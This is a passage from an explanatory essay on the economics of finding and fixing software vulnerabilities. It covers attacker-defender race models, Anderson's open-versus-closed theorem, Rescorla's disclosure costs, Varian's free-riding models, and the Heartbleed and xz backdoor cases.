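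The formula also underestimates the window for open projects because A doesn't stay constant once the fix is public. Suppose the 30 days include a ten-day patch gap, and attackers understand the fix as soon as it appears. With unlimited defenders, the mean window is then 14.3 days instead of 8.9. This is a reason to shorten the last part of the response time in particular. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the race that follows disclosure and found that automating exploit writing helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders. Most patches in their data already existed at disclosure, so writing them faster could help only a little. Getting users to install patches sooner could matter more than either kind of automation.

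### When repairs have to queue

These formulas treat L as fixed, but maintainers work through a queue. In the model by Cosandal and colleagues, defenders discover vulnerabilities and pass them to a team that repairs them in order of discovery. If the team can repair μ a week and receives γ, the average time from discovery to fix is 1/(μ − γ) weeks. For a team that can repair ten a week, that average is half a week if it receives eight a week and two weeks if it receives nine and a half.

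Queues also make the delay uneven. With unlimited defenders and a delay that averages 30 days but varies as it would in this queue, users are never exposed in 57% of cases, compared with 47% if the delay is fixed at 30 days. But the mean exposure window grows from 8.9 to 12.9 days, because a few vulnerabilities wait a very long time.

In Cosandal and colleagues' model, unlike the urn model, attackers attract more attackers. Each attacker using a vulnerability draws in others, then leaves after exploiting it. The attackers' net growth rate is the rate at which each draws in others minus the rate at which each leaves. The average number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if this growth rate is below both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare repair capacity, μ − γ. Otherwise a few long-lived vulnerabilities gather so many attackers that the average is infinite. For a fixed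 budget, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity, assuming that a unit of speed costs the same for discovery and repair.

Cosandal and colleagues use their formula to ask what happens if AI doubles the strength of both sides. Before the doubling, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover at 0.25 and spare repair capacity is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per vulnerability. Afterwards, the growth rate is 0.55 and the discovery rate only 0.50, so the average is unlimited, even though repair is much faster. This result depends on doubling the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave. If both had doubled, the growth rate would be 0.30, and by the same formula the average would fall to about 6.6 exploits.

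The simpler race formula also gives mixed results. With a fixed 30-day delay, doubling both A and D lengthens the mean exposure window from 11.2 to 16.1 days for a project with 5,000 defenders, because its users were already spending most of that window waiting for the fix. With 500 defenders, the window shrinks from 39.4 to 32.2 days, because finding the vulnerability was taking so long.

Faster discovery can lengthen the backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities by as much as ten times while repair capacity stayed the same. The backlog and the damage both grew, since overloaded teams also got worse at identifying urgent cases. At eight times the normal discovery speed, doubling repair capacity brought the risk score down to 0.66. Weakening the links between systems by 60% left it at 0.83, although Faghani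 describes that measure in the abstract as potentially more effective than faster repair in networks built around hubs. The inputs don't come from a real organisation, so the numbers are useful only for comparing scenarios.

### Fixed attackers and attackers who choose

The urn race and the game by Park and Park lead to opposite advice about secrecy, and the later paper doesn't cite the earlier one. They agree about the race itself. If everyone is equally skilled, Park and Park's rule for who wins a system gives the defenders d/(a + d), which equals D/(A + D), their chance in a race with no delay.

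The two models differ in who searches for vulnerabilities. Härtig and colleagues assume that 500 attackers search the program whether it is open or closed, so hiding the code slows each of them down but doesn't send any of them elsewhere. In Park and Park's game, searchers choose their targets, and the extra cost of searching a closed system drives away good hats more than bad ones. Härtig and colleagues also count a closed program's own staff as its defenders and treat every outsider as an attacker or a bystander, while Park and Park count only outsiders as defenders. A company with a large testing team is closer to Härtig and colleagues' urn model, and one that relies on outsiders to report its mistakes is closer to the game.

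The number of attackers matters as well as their share when the comparison includes a response time. Suppose 100 people search an open system, 20 of them attackers, and ten people search a closed one, five of them attackers. Each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of finding a given vulnerability. If fixes were instant, defenders would find it first 80% of the time in the open system and 50% in the closed one, as Park and Park would expect. With a response time of 60 days, users would stay safe 24% of the time in the open system and 37% in the closed one, because 20 attackers are more likely than five to find the vulnerability during those 60 days.

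The mean exposure window is still shorter for the open system, at 35 days compared with 134, because five defenders take 200 days on average to find anything. Which system is safer therefore depends on whether an attacker does most of the harm in the first hour or continues to do harm for months.

### The library problem

Härtig and colleagues found no convincing way to fit shared libraries into their model. Defenders who check a product usually stop where its code calls a library and trust the library to behave as documented. Attackers who fuzz the compiled product test all of it, including the libraries. A popular library's small team therefore has to defend it alone against the attackers of every product that contains it.

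The race formula shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose 100 products contain Picload, and each has five attackers and 50 defenders. With no delay, the defenders of a product's own code find a given mistake first 91% of the time. Picload has three maintainers and faces all 500 attackers, so its maintainers find a given mistake first 0.6% of the time. If every company lent Picload one of its 50 defenders, the figure would be 17%, and if each lent ten, 67%. The example somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because attackers who fuzz different products will often feed Picload much the same files and repeat one another's work.

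AI could supply the missing defenders, but Pesoli (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that maintainers don't automatically gain the capacity to handle the extra reports. Picload's three maintainers would then hear about their mistakes sooner but take longer to fix each one.

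## The view that openness cancels out and bug hunting may not pay

Opening the source code may also make no difference to security. In May 2002 Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, proved that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally, so an open program and a closed one end up equally secure. He set out the theorem in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and revised it in 2005 in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Between the two versions, Eric Rescorla, an American security engineer, asked whether defenders should hunt for vulnerabilities in released software at all.

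### Why testing pays off slowly

A large program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures. E. N. Adams saw this pattern in the 1980s in the bug records of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and later studies confirmed it.

Testers find the obvious mistakes first. After ten minutes they might find one that causes a failure every ten minutes on average, and after half an hour, with luck, one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. After a million hours they will have found nearly every mistake that causes a failure more than once in a million hours, and the rest are harder to find.

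Reliability growth models turn this into a formula. Each mistake has its own failure rate, E₁, E₂ and so on, which is the chance per hour that random testing triggers it. After t hours, a mistake with rate E is still in the program with probability e^(−Et). The failure rate of the whole program is the sum of what remains:

E₁e^(−E₁t) + E₂e^(−E₂t) + … ≈ K/t

K is a constant that reflects the quality of the original code. The chance that any one mistake survives falls exponentially with testing, but the total failure rate falls much more slowly, because the remaining mistakes are the ones that seldom show. In work with R. M. Brady and R. C. Ball, Anderson found that a failure rate of K/t corresponds to a wide spread of difficulty, with about as many mistakes in each tenfold band as in the next. Suppose 23 mistakes each show up once in 100 to 1,000 hours, another 23 once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours,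 and so on. K is then 10, so the program fails about every 100 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and every 1,000 hours after 10,000. Each halving of the failure rate takes twice as much testing as the one before.

The formula also works for vulnerabilities alone, if a program has enough of them. K/t is then the chance per hour that someone searching at random, including an attacker, finds a new vulnerability.

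### How the factor cancels

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every vulnerability λ times harder to find, for outside testers as well as attackers. In t hours, the testers then find only as many vulnerabilities as they would have found in t/λ hours with the source code. Because more vulnerabilities remain, an attacker with the source code would find them at a rate of λK/t per hour, instead of K/t. Attackers without it are λ times slower, so their rate is still K/t. Secrecy would reduce it to K/(λt) only if the testers had the source code and the attackers did not.

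If λ is 5, the ten-minute mistake takes 50 minutes to find and the 42-minute one takes three and a half hours. Testers will have removed fewer mistakes by any given date, but attackers need five times as long to find each one that remains. Anderson cited an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

A closed-source company also has its own testers, who can see the source code, but Anderson replied that their work soon matters little. Dozens of staff may test a large product for months, but tens of thousands of outsiders then use it. Even if λ were 100, 20,000 outsiders would do the work of 200 insiders. That comparison is doubtful for vulnerabilities if the outsiders are ordinary users, who seldom run into them.

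Anderson compared his theorem to one about auctions. Under ideal conditions, the average revenue is the same whether an auction is sealed-bid, rising, or one in which the losers also pay. Yet when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums and the Netherlands and Austria very little. The auction theorem helps designers identify which departures from the ideal to worry about, and Anderson wanted his own to do the same. His theorem assumes that a program has many independent vulnerabilities, that searchers find them at random, and that maintainers fix each one at once.

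### Equal odds, unequal exposure

The theorem covers the chance of finding a new vulnerability, but not how long users stay exposed. The following calculations of exposure are not Anderson's. Dividing both discovery rates by λ leaves the defenders' chance of coming first, D/(A + D), unchanged, but makes every wait λ times as long, including the one between an attacker's discovery and a defender's. With instant fixes and 500 equally skilled searchers on each side, the mean exposure window was 20 days with open code. If closing the code makes λ equal to 4, the window becomes 80 days, so a given vulnerability can do more harm even though defenders are just as likely to find it first.

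A whole program is different, because attackers and defenders are working on different vulnerabilities at any given date. With Anderson's spread of difficulty, the number of zero-days that attackers hold is K × ln(1 + A/D), and λ drops out again. If K is 10 and both sides search equally hard, attackers hold about seven at any time, whether the code is open or closed. A closed program with λ at 4 takes eight years to reach the state that an open one reaches in two. The longer window matters most for a small program with a handful of vulnerabilities of similar difficulty, but Anderson's statistics don't apply to such programs.

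Response time shifts the balance the other way, toward closed code, because a 30-day wait for a fix stays 30 days however hard the code is to search. In the example with 500 searchers on each side, closing the code raises the chance that users are safe throughout from 24% to 41%, since slower attackers are less likely to strike during the wait. However, the mean window still grows from 39 days to 96.

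### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson thought in 2005 that delays might be the most important exception, when most network attacks used vulnerabilities that already had patches. By Adams's figures, IBM had fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers often put off updates for fear of breaking something important. Attackers face delays too. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can check the Linux source code to see whether it applies, but trying it on Windows requires building test cases first.

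Some exceptions concern the code itself. New features bring new vulnerabilities, so a program may reach a point where each release adds about as many as repairs remove. Anderson expected commercial vendors to add features faster than volunteers do. Programmers who know that strangers will read their work may also write more carefully, which would give open projects a lower K.

He looked for evidence of this in Windows and Linux, which each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year although Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users. He reasoned that the extra testing should have made Windows far more reliable, so Linux must have had better code or better testers. His own formula doesn't support this inference. More users do more testing each year, but each hour finds fewer bugs because more testing has already been done, and the two effects cancel. The number found per year then depends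 on K and the program's age, so the formula predicts similar counts for programs of similar quality and age.

Vulnerabilities may also be related, so that one discovery leads to others. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed and the technology became largely ineffective. Defenders can also benefit from this, because a single tool or change in programming practice can remove a whole type of vulnerability.

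Hostile testers find more flaws because they are more motivated. When Sky encrypted the television channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they worked hard to break the encryption. People paid by a vendor to evaluate its product rarely try as hard.

Vendors have reasons to delay patches. Shipping a patch can contradict earlier claims of perfect protection, and governments may want early notice of a vulnerability so that they can exploit it for a while. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing, and the vendor's departments spent the time arguing over which of them was to blame. A company may also keep its code closed because testers who could read it would find bugs more easily, and its staff would have to fix many more of them to make the product equally reliable. Keeping the code closed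 saves the company money without making users any safer.

These exceptions don't all favor the same side, and Anderson didn't claim to know their net effect. He suggested studying a program that had split into an open and a closed version.

One of his examples suggests that defenders are at a disadvantage whether or not the source is open. In it, a system has a million vulnerabilities, each of which takes an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 of them, so there is a one in a thousand chance that the defender has found the one the attacker found.

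### Rescorla's cost comparison

*Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla's paper for a 2004 workshop on the economics of security, compares two histories of a vulnerability. In one, a defender finds it and tells the vendor, who publishes a fix and an announcement together. Attackers learn of it that day and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Those break-ins cost C_pub. In the other, an attacker finds it first and uses it quietly, perhaps with a few associates, until somebody notices and reports it. These private break-ins cost C_priv. The public break-ins then follow as before, so the total cost is C_priv + C_pub.

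The first history is plainly better. But a defender who has just found a vulnerability isn't choosing between the two, because the alternative to reporting it is silence, and perhaps nobody will ever find it again. If attackers would rediscover it with probability p, silence costs p(C_priv + C_pub) on average, while publication costs C_pub for certain. Publication reduces the damage only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

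Suppose that publishing the Picload flaw would cost late updaters $1 million, and that a secret campaign would do $500,000 of damage before anyone noticed. Publishing would reduce expected losses only if attackers had more than a two-thirds chance of finding the flaw themselves. If their chance was 10%, the secret campaign would have to do more than $9 million of damage for publishing to be worthwhile.

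Rescorla expected a vulnerability to do less damage while it was exploited privately than after it was published. Few attackers know about it during the private phase, and heavy use would soon alert a watchful administrator. One observer had put the average time before a leak at about a month. After publication, many machines stay unpatched for months. Rescorla admitted that there was no good data on private exploitation, and that attackers who hold a secret probably pick the more valuable targets.

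To estimate p, he assumed that searchers find vulnerabilities in random order, with each equally likely to come next. The chance of rediscovery then can't exceed the share of all vulnerabilities that anyone ever finds. If there are few vulnerabilities, discoveries should slow down as fewer remain. If discoveries don't slow down, there are so many vulnerabilities that p is close to zero.

Rescorla looked for a slowdown in discoveries using ICAT, an American government index of published vulnerabilities, and found no significant one in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group clearly declined. Pooling all 1,391, a method that exaggerates the decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years. But he couldn't measure how many people were searching. If total testing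 grows by a steady percentage each month, Anderson's K/t formula also gives a constant rate of discovery, even as the remaining vulnerabilities get harder to find.

Rescorla doubted that bug hunting was worthwhile even if it slowly depleted the supply of vulnerabilities. If attackers eventually find everything, p is 1 and the rule favours publishing, but damage that comes years later counts for less than damage now. On his fitted curve, a vulnerability takes about four years on average to be found. If future losses are discounted at 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only if an attacker's discovery costs at least 12% more than a defender's. At a 12% discount rate, it must cost at least 52% more. Rescorla doubted that the gap was that large, but with no data on the cost of an attacker's discovery (C_priv), he had little basis for ruling out 12%.

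The argument applies more strongly to open-source code. A closed-source vendor might avoid much of C_pub by including a fix in a routine update without announcing it. Rescorla thought open-source projects generally could not do this.

He limited the conclusion to routine reports of familiar types of mistake. Research into new types, or into tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, might still be worthwhile. Faster patching would lower C_pub and make publication more attractive.

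### Sparse or dense

Ten years later the same issue arose in the debate over whether American intelligence agencies should report the vulnerabilities they find or keep them for spying. Schneier (2014) argued in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* that the answer depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse, every repair hinders attackers. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so repairing those the Americans find hardly hinders the Chinese.

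Dan Geer, a security researcher at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, addressed the question that August in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Removing one vulnerability makes a difference if there are six, but no detectable difference if there are 6,000. Geer wanted the US government to pay ten times what any other buyer offered for vulnerabilities and publish the ones it bought, which makes sense only if there are few enough to buy up.

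Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but unevenly spread, with some much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. He therefore wanted the government to fix nearly all the vulnerabilities it found. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offered another compromise, that intensive work can clean up a particular program such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but the world's software is too large and changes too fast for anyone to clean up all of it.

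*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) cites Rice's theorem as a reason to doubt that a complete list of vulnerabilities is possible. Under the theorem, no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. That rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent people from finding every vulnerability in a particular program.

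Anderson's formula can put numbers on Schneier's uneven spread, though this step isn't in Anderson's papers. After t hours of searching, the next vulnerability found has an average discovery rate of 1/t, out of a total of K/t. Fixing it therefore lowers the attackers' chance of finding a vulnerability by a fraction of about 1/K. If K is 6, each repair removes about a sixth of that chance, even if thousands of much harder vulnerabilities remain. Geer's count, whether six or 6,000, should include only the vulnerabilities that attackers could realistically find.

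The same spread changes Rescorla's p. If someone finds a vulnerability after t total hours of searching by everyone, the chance that attackers find it in their next s hours is s/(s + t). If a program has been searched for a million hours and attackers search for 250,000 hours a year, the chance is 20% within one year and 50% within four. K doesn't appear in this formula. Rescorla's inference from a large pool to a low chance of rediscovery holds only if all vulnerabilities are equally hard to find. This doesn't settle the argument in favour of publishing, however, because p had to exceed two-thirds in the Picload example, and attackers would need eight years to reach that.

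### Replies to Rescorla

The first objections came in June 2004 on a cryptography mailing list. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that experience strongly suggested that different searchers' finds were correlated, and Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied rediscovery enough. Arnold Reinhold, whom Rescorla quoted in another message, objected to treating attackers as a single group. He argued that criminals and hostile governments were probably collecting vulnerabilities for later use, while amateurs who broke into systems to show off might be helping defenders by exposing the flaws. A stockpile that its owner uses sparingly won't leak within a month, so C_priv could be much larger than Rescorla assumed.

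Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, criticized the ICAT data, which often gave the wrong version for a vulnerability's first appearance and could be months out on its discovery. Ozment traced vulnerabilities through the source history of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, and found inconclusive signs that they were being depleted. In Microsoft's bulletins from 2002 to 2004, at least 14 of 182 credited vulnerabilities, or 7.7%, had more than one independent finder. By Rescorla's rule, a p of 7.7% would justify publication only if private exploitation did at least 12 times as much damage as public exploitation. But Ozment could count only people who reported the same flaw before Microsoft released its patch, usually within a few months, while p covers rediscovery over the whole life of the software.

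Economists also studied how disclosure affects vendors, a question Rescorla had set aside. He had mentioned the theory that embarrassment makes vendors write better software, but dismissed it for lack of evidence. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), first presented at the same 2004 workshop as Rescorla's paper, modelled a public body such as CERT/CC that sets a deadline for publication. In the model, vendors prefer to develop patches slowly because haste costs money, but each day of delay gives attackers another chance to find the flaw. A deadline somewhat shorter than the vendor would choose worked better than publishing at once or never publishing, even when some users failed to install the patch.

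Ozment reports that a separate empirical study by Arora and other colleagues found that immediate publication made vendors patch faster and more likely to patch at all, but also brought more attacks. Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan suggested, based on a model, that the best disclosure deadline depends on how difficult the patch is, how dangerous the vulnerability is and how many users it affects. When a vulnerability affects several vendors, as one in a shared library does, no deadline guarantees that they will all release a fix.

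Rescorla and the economists disagreed mainly about p, the probability that attackers will rediscover a flaw. Arora and colleagues assumed that this probability rises over time, in which case a disclosure deadline protects users. If attackers would probably never find the flaw, a deadline forces the release of a patch that also shows them where to look. Ozment criticised Arora and colleagues for not weighing the harm of early publication against the risk of rediscovery.

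Rescorla's objection is weakest before release, when nobody is running the software and a repair exposes no one. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that, because of automated searching, the share of known vulnerabilities a vendor fixes before shipping now matters more than the number it finds. Vendors tend to make the cheap repairs first. The flaws they put off are often in a product's basic design, and these are expensive to fix and can be valuable to attackers. An attacker who obtained the company's list of these flaws would not have to search for them.

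## The view that most users leave the looking to others

Anderson's theorem and the race between attackers and defenders both start from a given amount of searching for vulnerabilities, but someone has to do the searching. On the free-rider view, most users leave it to others, so popular code gets far less checking than would be worthwhile for users as a group.

### How separate efforts add up

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled how much effort self-interested people put into a system they share. Each user chooses an amount of effort, x, which costs c per unit. The system works with probability P(F), where F combines everyone's efforts into one number, and a working system is worth v to the user. The user's expected payoff is

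P(F)v − cx

A higher F makes the system more reliable, but each added unit helps less than the one before. How the efforts combine depends on the job, and Varian compared three possibilities, using the example of a walled city:

- Total effort: F is the sum of all efforts, as when the strength of one wall depends on how much work all the builders put in.
- Weakest link: F is the smallest effort, as when the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest part.
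- Best shot: F is the largest effort, as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

Under total effort, each user wants more work done until the next unit would cost that user more than it brings. This stopping point depends on v/c, the user's benefit per unit of cost. Suppose a bank's stopping point is a total of five units and a print shop's is three. If the total is below five, the bank gains by adding to it. At a total of five, the shop gains by cutting back any work it does, because each unit beyond the third costs it more than it brings. In equilibrium, the bank does all five units and the shop does none. With any number of users, the one with the highest v/c does all the work and the others free ride.

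A newcomer therefore raises the total only if their v/c is higher than everyone else's. A thousand identical users together stop at the same total as one user would, though the model doesn't determine which of them does the work. But the total that would be best for the group grows, because each unit of effort now benefits a thousand people.

### One user or a thousand

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the chance of success is P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is total effort. Each unit of effort then cuts the chance of failure to about 37% of its previous level. Searching for a vulnerability follows the same curve, because defenders with a discovery rate of D miss a given mistake for t days with probability e^(−Dt), so x corresponds to Dt.

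If total checking effort is x, the chance of failure is e^(−x). Let a safe Picload be worth v = $10,000 to each user and a unit of checking cost c = $1,000. A user who adds a little effort gains v × e^(−x) per unit and stops when that gain falls to c, which leaves a 10% chance of failure. For a group of n users, the gain per unit is n times as large, so the best total effort lowers the chance of failure to 1/(10n).

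| | One user | 1,000 users, each deciding alone | 1,000 users, best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of checking | 2.3 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Cost of checking | $2,303 | $2,303 | $9,210 |
| Chance of failure | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average losses, all users together | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Together, the thousand users lose about a million dollars on average. They could avoid this with another $6,907 of checking, which is less than $7 each. Nobody pays for it because, at a 10% chance of failure, another $100 of checking would be worth only $95 to the person who bought it, even though it would be worth about $95,000 to all the users combined.

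A project can be well tested even when nearly all its users are free riders, if one user has a great deal at stake. Suppose a safe Picload were worth $1 million to one of the thousand users. That user would pay for checking until the chance of failure was 0.1%, even though the other 999 paid nothing.

The user who does the checking may not be the one who can do it most cheaply. Suppose the bank has $100,000 at stake and pays $2,000 for a unit of checking, while an expert on the library has $5,000 at stake and could do a unit for $500. The bank's ratio of stake to cost (v/c) is 50 and the expert's is 10, so the bank does all the checking at four times the expert's cost.

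Varian showed that if one user decides first and the other can see the decision, total effort is the same or lower. A company with a v/c of 12 that decides first could do nothing and leave the work to one with a v/c of 10. The chance of failure would rise from 8.3% to 10%, but the first company would save the whole cost. With these curves, the company that decides first would need a v/c about five times as high as the other's before it preferred to do the work itself.

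### Reviewing code, writing it and installing patches

In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore matched these cases to tasks in software development. Searching for vulnerabilities depends roughly on total effort, because an hour of testing by anyone adds to the chance of finding a mistake. Writing code depends on the weakest link, because the most careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability. They concluded that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers.

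Code review is also partly a best-shot problem, in which the result depends on the single best effort. If only a specialist could recognise a subtle mistake, more ordinary readers do not help, and the mistake will be found only if a specialist reads the code carefully. By Varian's reasoning, this makes little difference to free riding, because one person still does the work while the others wait.

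Installing patches is different, because the print shop's server stays vulnerable when somebody else patches theirs. Inside one organisation, though, patching is often a weakest-link job, because an attacker who gets into one machine can often move on to others. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, call the weakest-link problem the public-goods problem that people in computer security recognise most often.

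In a weakest-link system, where security depends on the least careful person, people don't free ride, but they do get discouraged. Nobody gains by being more careful than that person, so any shared level of effort from zero up to the point where that person would stop can be an equilibrium. If a thousand departments each have a v/c of 10, the most careful equilibrium leaves a 10% chance of failure, which is also the best result for the group. If patching costs one department five times as much as the others, its v/c is 2 and that chance rises to 50% for everyone, though the best level for the group is still about 10%. Larger groups are more likely to include such a department. Varian found that adding people with varied costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable and a total-effort system more reliable.

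Users can also protect themselves in ways that help nobody else. Grossklags and colleagues added this choice, which they call self-insurance, to the model. A company with good backups loses less in an attack, whatever everyone else does, so it has less reason to pay for checking the shared code.

### Attackers keep what they find

The attackers' side has no such problem, because a criminal who finds a vulnerability can keep it secret and collect all the profit.

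In a short note on adversaries, Varian assumed that each unit of the attacker's effort, y, cancels a unit of the defender's, x, so the system survives with probability P(x − y). Attacking costs d per unit, and a failure is worth w to the attacker. The outcome depends on who has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio, c/v, is below the attacker's, d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can.

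That second result doesn't quite follow from the assumptions. If each unit of defence helps less than the last, each unit of attack does more damage than the last, so an attacker who gains by continuing would continue to the limit. The defender might then accept some risk rather than spend everything. Comparing the two ratios still helps show who has the stronger reason to persist.

Free riding distorts that comparison because each defender counts only their own losses, while an attacker counts the gains from every victim. In the Picload example, each user's c/v is 0.1. A criminal who could make $500 from each of the thousand users, at $1,000 per unit of effort, has a d/w of only 0.002 and so has reason to continue. If the users pooled their stakes, their c/v would fall to 0.0001, and by Varian's rule the criminal would give up.

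### Why more experts may not help

*Are Security Experts Useful?* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, 2010) tested whether adding knowledgeable people helps, using a game with two kinds of player. Every player faces a possible loss, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and can pay a cost b for full protection. Naive players protect themselves whenever their own loss exceeds b, without considering anyone else. Experts know that other players' choices affect them too, and choose whatever is best for themselves.

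Suppose six players are in a best-shot game, in which one player's protection covers everybody, and b is 0.5. If all six are naive, the probability that at least one protects is 98.4%. It falls to 87.5% if three are experts who don't know how much the others stand to lose, and to 50% if five are. The experts never protect if at least one player is naive. A naive player fails to protect with probability at most b, so an expert's expected loss from waiting is always less than the cost of protection.

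Johnson and colleagues found that adding selfish experts did not raise the expected level of protection in any of the three kinds of game. In a six-player total-effort game, an expert gets only a sixth of the benefit of their own protection. If protection costs 0.1, an expert therefore protects only when the loss is above 0.6, while a naive player protects when it is above 0.1. Experts who shared the cost did far better, and in the best-shot example six of them would protect the system more than 99.99% of the time.

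The result covers only experts who understand who else might do the work but are no better at it and need no less effort to do it. Somebody who can find in a day what takes others a month has a low c, and adding that person to a total-effort job can raise the total. The game better describes a company's security department that could check a library but reasonably assumes that its authors already have.

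### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections to websites, mail servers and much else. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message along with the message's length, and the other machine sends the same message back. Like Picload, OpenSSL did not check a number that a stranger had supplied, in this case the stated length. Anyone could send a few bytes, claim to have sent up to 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and private keys. The repair was to add the missing check.

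The dates come from *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues. The heartbeat code went into OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in a release on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, found the mistake on 21 March 2014, so it had been in released code for just over two years. Google patched its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the mistake independently on 2 April. That was 12 days after Mehta found it, not two days as Schneier wrote. OpenSSL published the fix on 7 April.

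Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. A survey by Netcraft had found the heartbeat feature switched on at 17.5% of all encrypted sites.

OpenSSL had very little money for checking its code. Steve Marquess, who raised funds for the project, wrote that April in an essay reprinted by Zeus News that donations came to about $2,000 a year and that total income had never exceeded $1 million. One developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL without an ordinary job elsewhere. At the $250 an hour that the project charged for consulting, a year's donations would have paid for eight hours of work. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, estimated 20 hours a year for over half a million lines of code. In the week after the news broke, about 200 people gave a total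 of roughly $9,000.

OpenSSL's users did pay for some work, but nearly all the project's commercial contracts were for particular features, help with a customer's own problem, or certification that American government buyers required. Hardly any covered code review or general maintenance. Marquess thought the certification work may even have harmed the shared code, because it took up developers' time. The free-rider view predicts this pattern of spending, since customers have reason to buy features they need themselves but less reason to pay for a review that benefits every user.

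Each user saved very little by not paying for an audit. Cox reports in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that researchers estimated an audit costing around $100,000 would have caught the mistake. Figures from Durumeric and colleagues imply that between 108,000 and 248,000 of the million most popular sites were exposed. Split among those sites, the audit would have cost each one between 40 and 93 cents. However, the estimate benefits from hindsight, because an auditor in 2013 would not have known which few lines to check.

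Other details fit the view less well. The programmer who wrote the heartbeat code had helped write its specification, and the OpenSSL team reviewed the code. Marquess pointed out that academics had studied OpenSSL closely for years, and that finding this bug would have been "a feather in the cap" of any of them. The project was also short of developers as well as money, with about $100,000 of signed contracts that no qualified developer had time to carry out.

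Somebody with a large stake did eventually look, as in Varian's model, but only after two years. Attackers may not have been looking either. Durumeric and colleagues checked traffic recorded at four sites and found no sign of an attack before the announcement, though that can't rule out attacks elsewhere. Attempted attacks began within a day of the announcement and came from almost 700 sources.

### The xz back door

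The xz case, which involved a deliberate back door, shows how free riding can let an attacker into a project. Lasse Collin began XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, in 2005 and maintained it in spare time without pay. Linux systems everywhere came to use it. Russ Cox, a programmer at Google, describes what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

On 29 October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. From April 2022 two other accounts, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", both probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged a change of maintainer. Collin replied on 8 June that he had long-term mental health problems, that Jia Tan had helped him, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first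 release.

The attacker now controlled much of the remaining checking of XZ. In the same month Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports on XZ from Google's free fuzzing service, and in July disabled part of the code during fuzzing. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan hid the back door in files that looked like test data, and the next day published a release that activated it. On some Linux systems it would have let the attacker run commands through ssh, the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

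Reading the public source code would not have been enough to find the back door in xz. Collin confirmed on the project's own site (Tukaani, *xz backdoor*, 2024) that the code that triggered it was never in the public repository. That code was only in the packaged release that Linux distributors downloaded, and the rest of the back door was in compressed files that nobody could read as text.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the back door in XZ without looking for vulnerabilities. Freund was trying to quieten a machine to measure small differences in speed, as described under the name andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on a Linux news site. The ssh program was using a surprising amount of processor time on logins that failed immediately. Freund traced the time to XZ's library, then remembered an odd error message from some tests a few weeks earlier.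 Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". In the public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) timed a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the back door and 0.3 without it.

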